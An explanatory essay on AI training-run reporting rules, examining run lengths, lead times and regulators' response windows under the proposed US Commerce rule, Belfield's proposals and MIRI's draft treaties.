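# When large AI training runs are reported, and how much time the notice leaves to act

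## Training runs and the points at which they can be reported

A training run is the computing job, or linked series of jobs, that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The largest models have a trillion or more parameters. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because more computation tends to produce a more capable model, several governments and several proposed treaties call for developers to send a notification of their largest runs to a regulator, a treaty body or another state. The proposals differ on when the developer must send it, which affects whether the recipient can still do anything about the run.

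A training run's size is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. A compute threshold is the total FLOP above which a rule applies to a run or a model.

### From first experiments to release

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of the same name, describes one development effort in enough detail to follow it from beginning to end. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for any one piece of text.

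Microsoft's team started work well before the main run. It built what it calls a scaling ladder, which is one design at a series of sizes, from 365 million active parameters upwards. The team tested proposed changes at several sizes because gains in a small model often shrink in a larger one. The design went through five generations. One earlier version, with 23 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments into which developers cut text), as many as the final model received in its main phase. By simple arithmetic, that earlier run took about two-thirds as much computation as the main phase, so a preliminary run can be large in its own right. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the commercial reason for this preparation, which is that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms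 before it commits to a long and costly run.

Most spending on research computing goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final run's share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending covers experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These figures have wide error bars, and they measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final run's share of operations is probably somewhat higher. Still, a duty to report only final runs leaves most of the spending unreported.

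The next stage is planning. Microsoft's engineers used scaling laws (fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its computation), the number of tokens and the efficiency of earlier runs to work out how much computation the model would need. They then calculated the chips, electrical power, cooling, networking and storage this would require. By this stage a developer knows roughly how large the run will be and where it will take place, and has reserved the hardware, but has not started training. This is the appropriate stage for a notice of **intent**.

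The main run begins with pre-training, a long phase that builds a model's general abilities, typically by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Microsoft, for example, used 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a single site. The first step of pre-training is the natural time for a notice of **start**, although a developer that has already done a series of earlier runs could argue for other dates.

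During the run, the training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at that point. Microsoft's checkpoints also held the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators, so that the job could resume where it had left off after a failure. Microsoft's engineers also made pre-training deterministic, so two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce models that are identical to the last bit. Checkpoints matter for reporting because anyone with access can load one and test the unfinished model. **Milestone** reports are made during the run and may be triggered by a date, an amount of computation or a measured ability.

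After pre-training, Microsoft ran what it calls mid-training, in which the model trained on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with longer documents and more weight on science, mathematics and code. The next phase, post-training, refines and extends a model's abilities. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. Microsoft ran three RL efforts in parallel, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It merged the results into one model, then ran a short final round of RL.

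Microsoft's staff carried out red teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful behaviour from a model) throughout development and trained against the weaknesses they found. A developer may also use a model internally before releasing it to the public. A notice of completion could therefore refer to the end of pre-training, the end of post-training or the release, and a rule that does not specify which gives the developer considerable freedom over when to report.

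### How long a run lasts

The length of a run, D, follows from its size and the speed of the hardware:

D = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data, for memory and for each other. The formula gives the time in seconds, and dividing by 86,400 converts it to days.

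A hypothetical training run, using round numbers for illustration, requires 5×10^26 FLOP and runs on 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips together deliver 4.8×10^19 useful FLOP per second, so the run takes about 1.04×10^7 seconds, or 120 days. At a steady pace, it passes 10^26 FLOP on about day 24 and its halfway point on day 60.

The developer has considerable control over D. With 240,000 chips the same run takes 60 days. At 20% utilisation it takes about 240. In fact 40% is on the generous side by recent evidence: Microsoft AI sustained about 20%, and Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training when they costed the Chinese models. (Such percentages depend on which rated speed one divides by, so comparisons between developers are loose.)

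Breakdowns stretch a run further. Microsoft's 20% utilisation applies only while the job is running. A separate measure, goodput, is the ideal duration as a share of the actual one. Pre-training reached 90% goodput with 51 hours of overhead. If those 51 hours are the missing tenth, pre-training took about 510 hours, or 21 days. The formula gives a similar figure of about 20 days at 20% utilisation and 90% goodput, assuming the run needed about 6×10^24 FLOP, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. This level of reliability is fairly new. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook for Meta's OPT model, whose engineers could not keep a 128-node cluster training for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

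Microsoft's three weeks are short beside the largest runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI systems, examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020, taking "frontier" to mean among the five largest by computation at publication. It found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). In a broader collection of notable models reaching back to 2010, Epoch AI found slower growth of 1.2 times a year. Some of the best-known entries in that collection are these:

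| Model | Developer | Published | Training computation (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 |

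Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, training computation rose about seventeenfold while the length of the run hardly changed, so xAI must have got the extra computation from more and faster chips. These few models do not refute the longer trend, but they are a reason not to extrapolate it with much confidence. A long run can also use much less computation than a shorter one. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and used about a ninetieth of Grok 3's computation.

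### Why runs do not grow indefinitely

A developer short of chips could in principle train for years. Sevilla and colleagues argue that this would waste money, because a rival who started later with better equipment would overtake the developer.

Suppose a developer must finish a training run by a fixed deadline T and chooses a starting date S. The computing speed a dollar buys grows exponentially, at a rate g_H per year. If the developer buys its chips at S and keeps them, the total computation per dollar is the speed a dollar buys at S multiplied by the time remaining, T − S. Waiting increases the speed but shortens the run. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best length of 1/g_H, or about 3.6 years using a 2022 estimate of 0.281 for g_H.

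Algorithmic progress makes the best training length much shorter. Developers largely fix the training recipe at the outset, so starting later also means using a better recipe. The best length becomes 1/(g_H + g_S), where g_S is the rate of algorithmic progress. The 2022 figures gave 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the inputs to a threefold improvement a year in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware. These are continuous rates of about 1.10 and 0.30, which give a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing at 1.4 times a year, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

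More recent work moves the estimate in both directions. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which budgets rise and the developer buys newer chips during the run, which gives 10.2 months on the older growth rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that software improves several times over each year, perhaps tenfold or more, with very large uncertainty. A tenfold rate in the same formula would lower the limit to about 4.6 months, not much longer than the 120-day example. However, the essay attributes much of the improvement to better data. A developer can add some new data to a run already under way, and to that extent has less reason to delay the start.

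The model is more useful as an upper limit on the length of training runs than as a description of how developers choose that length. It assumes a fixed deadline and smooth progress. Laboratories do not optimise explicitly in this way, but the model predicts that those that stray far from the best length will fall behind. Most of the factors it omits favour shorter runs. Uncertainty makes long commitments unattractive, and a developer that rents its chips has reason to wait and then use a very large number of them for a short time. Competition also matters. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes OpenAI's choice to extend post-training on a smaller model partly to the time that a new multi-month pre-training run would have taken.

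### Where a run ends

The formula and the economic limit both fit pre-training best. Post-training can be much shorter, and its boundaries are harder to find.

This phase can take up much of a training run's time while using little of its computation. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small open model, lists about 23 days of pre-training on up to 512 chips, 20 hours of training on long texts, 7 days of mid-training on 64 chips and about ten further days on smaller and varying numbers of machines. If these phases followed one another, everything after pre-training took some 18 of the 41 days but only about 3% of the FLOP. Reinforcement learning is especially slow for the amount of computation it uses, because the model must generate its attempts before they can be scored. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 5 to 20% for it in their main text, and only 1 to 10% in their appendix. If the developer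 in the 120-day example added a tenth as much computation in RL on the same chips at 10% utilisation, it would take another 48 days.

The starting date can be just as unclear. Microsoft AI's RL runs sometimes collapsed, and the engineers restarted them by training a fresh copy of the base model on outputs saved from the failed run. They used the same method to carry progress over to newer base models as they became available. Part of the RL behind MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore done on earlier models than the one Microsoft released, so the RL has no single start date.

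Post-training can also continue long after pre-training ends. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. This is an outside analyst's claim, but if it is right, the 8.6-month limit is a poor guide to how long a model can keep improving, because each new round of post-training can use the latest methods without repeating the expensive first phase.

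OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back larger RL runs intended for future versions of Astra, then restarted one of them on 28 August 2026 while it was preparing Astra for release. If OpenAI had sent a completion notice for Astra at that point, a large run for future versions would already have been under way.

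## Calculating whether a notice leaves enough time

A notice helps its recipient inspect or stop a training run only if the recipient can act before the run has gone too far. Arms-control officials applied a similar test to nuclear treaties. Former ambassador Paul Nitze defined effective verification at US Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a US–Soviet agreement to eliminate a class of missiles. He said the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit, as Hafemeister recounts in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Applying this test to a training run means comparing three lengths of time: the lead time L, the run length D and the recipient's response time R.

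### The two deadlines

Suppose the recipient counts days from the moment the notice arrives. The run starts on day L and finishes on day L + D. If training had already begun when the notice arrived, L is negative. The recipient takes effective action on day R. Two conditions follow:

- Action comes before the start if R ≤ L.
- Action comes before completion if R ≤ L + D.

The share of the run already done when action takes effect is (R − L) ÷ D. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 means the run has finished. If the chips work at a steady pace, the result is also the share of the run's FLOP already used.

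D appears only in the second condition, so a long run gives a slow regulator more time to intervene partway through, but no more time to stop the run from starting.

The table applies the formula to the 120-day example run, for response times of 30, 90 and 180 days.

| When the notice arrives | L (days) | Share done if R = 30 | Share done if R = 90 | Share done if R = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days before the start | 90 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
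| 14 days after the start | −14 | 37% | 87% | Finished |
| Day 60 of the run | −60 | 75% | Finished | Finished |
| Two weeks after completion | −134 | Finished | Finished | Finished |

The second condition also gives the latest useful date for a notice. To act before the run is complete, the recipient needs a lead time of at least R − D. For this run, a regulator that takes 90 days to act needs the notice by day 30, and one that takes 180 days needs it at least 60 days before the start.

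Even a small percentage of a run this large can be a lot of computation. At 37%, the run has used about 1.8×10^26 FLOP, almost nine times the computation used to train GPT-4, so stopping it there could still leave the developer with a capable model.

### From a response time to a chance

A recipient rarely knows R in advance. If R is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 150 days, the chance of acting before completion is (L + D − 30) ÷ 120, again limited to between 0 and 1. The 120 is the width of the range, 150 − 30, and equals the length of the run only by coincidence. Replacing L + D with L gives the chance of acting before the start.

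| When the notice arrives | Chance of acting before the start | Chance of acting before completion | Average share done when action lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days before the start | 50% | 100% | 13% |
| 14 days after the start | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| Day 60 of the run | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Two weeks after completion | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These figures, like those in the first table, are illustrations, not estimates of how fast any real regulator works. The last column counts a finished run as 100%. It shows why the chance of acting before the run finishes makes a late notice look more useful than it is, because a regulator told on day 14 will probably act in time, but on average most of the training is over when it does.

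Under these assumptions, 30 days' notice before the start of a run guarantees action before the run is complete, although on average half of the run is over by the time action is taken. Longer notice lowers that share and makes action before the start more likely, and 150 days' notice makes it certain.

The least realistic assumption in the example is probably that R is spread evenly, since a court case or a diplomatic dispute could make a few responses very slow. If R had a one-in-five chance of exceeding 210 days and otherwise followed the same spread, the 100% in the top row would fall to 80% and the 63% below it to 51%.

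Security engineers have long used this kind of calculation. Sandia National Labs' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* describes software that estimates the probability that a response force will arrive before intruders complete their task. The software accounts for detection, assessment, communications and delay, and lets the user vary the inputs to see which matter most. The tables above leave out detection, on the assumption that the developer sends the notice. If the recipient had only an 80% chance of learning about the run, every probability in the second table would fall by a fifth.

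The required chance of acting in time depends on whether the goal is to deter developers or to stop a particular run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development and monitor each other. With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is just enough to deter it at the start of the pause. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A probability that deters most developers may therefore be much too low for a regulator that has to stop a particular run.

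### Runs that finish sooner than expected

The developer can change D. If it doubles the chips in the example, the run takes 60 days, and the chance of acting on a day-14 notice before the run ends drops from 63% to 13%. A notice on day 60 arrives as the run ends. Notice given 90 days before the start still leaves just enough time.

The developer can also speed up after sending the notice. Epoch AI thinks that, with engineering effort, a developer can add newly acquired chips partway through a run. If the developer in the example doubled its chips on day 14, just as the notice went out, the remaining 106 days of work would take 53 days, and the regulator's chance would be 19%.

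The total FLOP in a notice is a poor guide to how much time is left. According to Epoch AI's records, Amazon Titan and Falcon-180B, both published in September 2023, used 4.8×10^24 and 3.8×10^24 FLOP, but Titan trained for 48 days and Falcon for 180. A regulator that received a notice on day 14 of each run and took 90 days to respond would have acted 56 days after Titan finished, but 58% of the way through Falcon's training. A useful notice therefore also needs to include the expected completion date, or the number of chips and their utilisation.

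It is unclear whether the largest runs will become longer or shorter. Epoch AI found that they had been getting longer, which would help recipients of late notices, but it expects that developers who reach the economic limit of about nine months could use more chips instead of training for longer. That limit is disputed. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found past run lengths consistent with all but the shortest of the upper bounds from the model behind it, but its analysis did not support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length.

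The length of a run of fixed size is easier to predict, because it falls as hardware improves. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A developer whose own computing power grew at that rate could complete the 120-day run in 48 days a year later. If a compute threshold stays the same, the smallest reportable runs will tend to leave less time to act each year.

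Gan finds the same problem in a pause between rival states. Detection and response together must take less time than the trailing country would need to catch up by cheating. Because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, that catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between them has not changed. A rule requiring detection within a year would be adequate on the first day, but a year into the pause, detecting a violation after ten months would be too late. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, but any fixed response standard has this weakness if the threat it guards against can develop faster over time.

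Nuclear inspectors deal with this by assuming that a state is well prepared. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) guidance, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets detection time at roughly the time a state would need to convert diverted material into bomb components if it had already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts. The equivalent for AI would be to base the notice period on the shortest run that a developer's hardware allows, not on a typical run. Detection that takes as long as conversion leaves no time to respond, so the notice period would also have to allow for R.

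### Danger before completion

The recipient may also have to act before the run ends. If a dangerous ability appears after a fraction f of the run, the deadline is day L + fD. An ability that appears halfway through the example run has the same effect on the recipient's chances as doubling the chips. If it appears a quarter of the way through, 90 days' notice gives a 75% chance of acting first, and a notice on day 14 gives no chance.

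Nobody can yet estimate f reliably. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that a model's loss, its average error on the training task, can fall smoothly while an ability appears suddenly. The paper studies 466 runs of small models that exhibit "grokking", a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has learned its training examples. Changes to the training altered the time taken to reach this improvement by a factor of about 100. The paper argues that forecasting is possible, but its fitted calibrations did not transfer from one training regime to another. This is a serious limitation for a regulator, because developers change their methods between runs. The results may also not hold for large models.

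Developers accept that a model can be dangerous before it is released. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. When it placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

### Changed plans, late notices and false ones

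An advance notice reports a plan, and the actual L may differ. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back larger RL runs and paused RL training for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy, which gave outsiders more time than its plans had implied. If the example run were paused for two weeks, the chance of acting on a day-14 notice before the run is complete would rise from 63% to 75%.

A developer may also start a run earlier than planned. If it gives 90 days' notice and then starts 30 days early, the chance of acting before the start falls from 50% to 25%. A notice that arrives 30 days late has the same effect. A standstill period, during which the run may not begin, removes this risk for as long as it lasts, if the developer observes it. Otherwise, the recipient depends on the developer for prompt updates. OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the US government of its decision to delay Astra's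 release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

False or missing notices are worse, because the recipient cannot begin its response until it discovers the run. A similar delay occurred under the INF Treaty, which required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles by 1 November 1989. The United States learned of undeclared SS-23s in three Eastern European countries only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, but the US government concluded that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty.

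A missing or incorrect notice is not always an attempt to cheat. Hafemeister describes errors in the Soviet Union's declared data, which it corrected, and unannounced movements of training launchers. The two sides disagreed over whether the treaty required notice of those movements. He attributes these and four other violations he lists mostly to sloppiness and disputes over procedure. A recipient therefore has to spend part of R finding out whether an irregularity matters.

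*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting for undeclared clusters and looking for implausible declarations, such as a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computation on weather simulations. Training spread over many small clusters would be harder to find this way, although whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still help.

### What a developer can say early

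All of this favours early notice. The drawback is that a developer knows less about its model before training than it will later.

A developer can describe what will go into a training run before it starts. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system in which an applicant would have to specify precisely how many FLOP it planned to use. Regulators would also want to examine a new architecture before a developer trained it at scale for the first time. Experts can use scaling laws to forecast the model's overall loss from the planned size. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that sudden transitions prevent this kind of extrapolation for individual abilities, so a regulator could have an accurate forecast of the loss and still not know whether the model will be able to break into computer systems. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how models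 change during training, observes that researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely say beforehand what they expect a model to do.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) makes some progress on prediction. It tests a method for predicting unsafe behaviour before fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. When Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained on apparently harmless instructions, its rate of unsafe responses rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method had predicted 52.10%. On a second dataset, which included discussions of safety, it predicted 47.25% and the actual rate was 41.85%. The method did much better than random guessing and detected a risk that was not obvious from the data, but in the first case it predicted almost three times the actual rise. It also used a finished model, which a developer does not have before pre-training.

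The effects of reinforcement learning are similarly hard to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines which problems a model will get better at. On two base models, signals available beforehand captured only 30% and 24% of the explainable variation in improvement, and both figures have wide intervals. Existing checkpoints predicted improvement better. A model's final accuracy was considerably easier to predict than its improvement, which is mildly encouraging for regulators because they care more about what the finished model can do than how much it has improved.

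Better science could make early notices more informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different runs, with some large exceptions, so a developer's previous runs are a partial guide to its next one. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that researchers will identify the levels of loss at which particular kinds of ability tend to appear. A developer could then include in its first notice the dates when it expects those abilities to appear. For now, developers still learn a good deal from testing the model itself. OpenAI at first thought only that Astra might reach the Critical level. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded that Astra did.

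The lack of information matters most to governments that want to decide before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier runs, and that regulators might later require a risk assessment or even prior approval. It notes that developers do much planning and many internal checks before such a run, so they should have plenty to put in an early notice. A simple notification can consist of those plans, but deciding whether to approve the run also requires judging what the model will be able to do, when the evidence is weakest.

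A later report can supply some of the missing evidence, and an early notice can give a regulator time to prepare to act on it. Suppose a training run lasts 120 days, and the regulator needs 60 days to prepare, including assembling staff and arranging access, and then 30 days for work that depends on test results from the run. If it first hears of the run on day 60, when it receives those results, it finishes on day 150, 30 days after training ends. If it also received a notice 90 days before the run started and prepared then, it can finish on day 90, 30 days before training ends.

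## Notifying intent before training begins

How much the recipient can do with a notice of intent depends mainly on whether the developer must then wait before training.

If the developer only has to give notice, it can report the planned run and begin whenever it likes, so the lead time L depends on its schedule and the reporting rules. The recipient can ask questions, book testers and prepare for the finished model. It needs a separate legal power to stop the run, and it has to use that power quickly.

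A standstill period forbids the developer to begin training for a fixed number of days, W, after sending the notice. L is then at least W, so a recipient whose response time R is no longer than W can always act before the start. Competition authorities use the same rule for large mergers. The recipient still has to act before the period ends, because the run can then go ahead. With the range of response times given earlier, a 30-day standstill period is almost never long enough for the recipient to act before the start, and a 90-day period is long enough half the time.

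Under prior approval, the developer may not begin the run until the recipient agrees, however long the review takes, and it bears the cost of the delay. Some approval systems soften this with deemed approval, which grants permission automatically if the reviewing body does not answer within a set time. A developer approved this way is in much the same position as one whose standstill period has ended, except that it holds a permission, which may make the run harder to stop later.

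### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The United States considered a notice-only system in 2024. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It applied to any American company conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months. It also applied to companies acquiring computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second.

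Companies would have reported by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each time listing what they planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent each company questions about its training activities, security and red-teaming results. The company would have had 30 calendar days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete submission and 7 days to answer any follow-up questions.

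The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, imposed no standstill period on the company, and gave BIS no power to refuse a run. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to survey industries that matter to national defence. BIS wanted to learn, among other things, whether it should do more to stimulate the development of advanced models.

The burden on companies would have been modest. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

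The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed Commerce to collect the information. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's note on chip exports, calls the order "now-repealed". BIS had collected some of the information through a mandatory survey in January 2024, but the rule's regular reports seem never to have begun.

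### How much notice the quarterly dates would have given

The government's lead time would have depended on when the company made its plan and where the start of training fell in the quarter, so the six-month window would not have guaranteed six months' warning.

Suppose a company forms its plan *a* months before the run starts. The run becomes reportable once the plan exists and the start is no more than six months away. This happens *m* months before the start, where *m* is the smaller of *a* and 6. The company reports on the next quarterly date, which may be the same day or almost three months later. The time from the report to the start, *L*, is therefore between *m* − 3 and *m* months, and averages *m* − 1.5 if start dates are spread evenly over the quarter.

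| Plan formed before the start | Shortest L (months) | Longest L (months) | Average L (months) | Chance that notice comes after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or more | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 2 months | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 month | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |

Scheduling a run one day later could have shortened the notice by 90 days. A company that had long planned to start on 15 October would have had to include the run in its report of 15 April, 183 days ahead. If it had planned to start on 16 October, it could have waited until its report of 15 July, 93 days ahead.

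A company that decided on 16 April to start training on 16 May would also have reported on 15 July, 60 days into the run. The 120-day example run would have been half done by then. A run of exactly 10^26 FLOP on the same chips takes about 24 days, so it would have finished five weeks earlier.

The largest pre-training runs probably belong in the top row of the table, because developers have to arrange the chips and power long in advance. Reinforcement learning (RL) is more likely to cause late notices. The proposed rule counted it as training, and a developer that already has the chips and a base model can start a large RL run soon after deciding to. OpenAI's decisions to hold back and restart its runs in the summer of 2026 show how quickly such plans can change. The rule also did not define when a developer "plans" a run, so a developer could have delayed its report by leaving the decision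 open.

The duty to report clusters would have given some protection against this. A single cluster just below the reporting limit, running at 40% utilisation, needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A company finishing a reportable run faster would normally have needed a reportable cluster, and BIS would often have heard about the cluster first.

Even a timely first email only had to identify the planned activity, and the useful details would have come in the company's answers to BIS's questions. If BIS took a week to send its questions, a company that had given 93 days' notice could have answered them 56 days before training began. One correction and one round of follow-up questions could have left only 35 days before training, without counting the time BIS needed to read the answers. For the run reported on day 60, the first full answers could have arrived on day 97 of 120.

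BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, which it had chosen partly to make planning easier for companies. A deadline tied to the run would have given better warning. For example, a rule could require a company to report within a week of deciding on a run and at least 30 days before starting it. The 30-day minimum would in effect impose a standstill period on any company that decided late.

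### Sharing the expected dates

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that companies disclose several things before a frontier run begins, including its expected start and end dates, its expected FLOP and the computing power of the cluster. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", as appropriate, and to share more detailed information with governments than they could publish.

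Belfield argues for the dates mainly because they help other people prepare. Government testing institutes could reserve staff for the weeks when the model will be ready, which might speed up the evaluation. Cybersecurity agencies would know when a run most needs protection from spies and saboteurs. With enough warning, police forces, schools and job centres could also prepare for the release. Belfield wants companies to state in advance which outside groups will test the model and how many weeks they will have, so that people can check afterwards whether the companies kept their word. Neither the preparation nor the checking requires a power to stop the run.

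Dates also let the recipient check the rest of the notice. Belfield suggests comparing the length of the run with its FLOP, its data and the company's forecast of the model's abilities, and asking questions if they are inconsistent. If the developer in the 120-day example declared the same dates and FLOP but twice as many chips, the implied utilisation would be 20% instead of 40%. Utilisation that low is possible, since Microsoft AI's was about 20%. But the extra chips could also mean that the developer expects to finish early, or to train a much larger model than it has declared, so the regulator would have reason to ask about them before the run starts.

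Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) goes further, following notice with risk assessment and then approval. For the risk assessment, a developer might have to submit a structured argument that its run is acceptably safe, similar to the safety cases that nuclear plant operators prepare. It would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, information security and plans for testing. Approval would work as it already does for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the developer could not satisfy the regulator that the risks were low enough, the run would not go ahead.

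The number of reviews would be manageable on Belfield's figures. He expects regulation to focus on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two frontier runs a year, which would mean 5 to 20 reviews a year. If each review took 90 days, the regulator would have one to five open at a time on average. There could be more reviews now that developers follow pre-training with large RL runs, especially if each RL run needs its own approval.

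### What happens when the reviewer is slow

Two draft treaties from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require prior approval for much smaller runs. MIRI is an American research group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to make it safe. The first draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a revised version.

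Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used for GPT-4. Both require any permitted run above 10^22 FLOP to be reported to an international body before it starts. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the body's staff can examine the data. The drafts differ in what happens if nobody responds to the report.

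If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* treats 30 days without a response as approval. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, but a country can appeal against excessive delay. The article does not explicitly forbid the developer from starting during the 30 days, but the deadline would make little sense if the developer could start early.

Scher and colleagues propose replacing the deadline with on-site approval. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be physically present at the training facility and give written approval before training begins. Either country's inspectors could withhold approval or require changes.

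Runs of this size can be very short, so a late decision is often useless. On 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a 10^22 FLOP run takes about seven hours and a 10^24 FLOP run about 29 days. The table shows the 29-day run, assuming the developer starts as soon as the rules allow.

| Rule | Reviewer needs 20 days | Reviewer needs 45 days | Reviewer never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice, 14 days before the start | 21% done | Finished | Run starts on day 14 |
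| 30-day standstill period | Not started | 52% done | Run starts on day 30 |
| Approval after 30 days' silence, no extension | Not started | 52% done | Run starts on day 30 |
| Approval after 30 days' silence, with extension | Not started | Not started | Run waits for the extension to end or an appeal to succeed |
| Written approval | Not started | Not started | Run never starts |

(In the fourth row, "never responds" means that the agency asks for more time and then makes no decision.)

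The book's deadline barely constrains a slow but well-organised agency, which can keep control by sending a message every so often. It matters more for an agency that has so many reports that it loses track of some. Such an agency would approve runs that nobody had reviewed, and the developer would have done nothing wrong. The agency might then have trouble stopping the run, because the power to pause in Article IV depends on monitoring that finds worrying abilities or behaviour. A reviewer who finished on day 45 and disliked the plan might not have evidence of either.

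It is also unclear how a request for more documents affects the 30 days. Approval follows from "nonresponse", and a request is arguably a response. If so, the agency could prevent automatic approval by requesting documents, without formally extending the period. The drafters could easily settle this by saying when the 30-day period starts and what stops it.

Requiring written approval prevents a run from being permitted by accident, but it also lets two rival governments block a run by doing nothing. The article on training in Scher and colleagues' draft sets no time limit for the inspectors and provides no appeal. An unrelated dispute between the United States and China could therefore delay harmless research in a third country. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these can include a presumption of approval.

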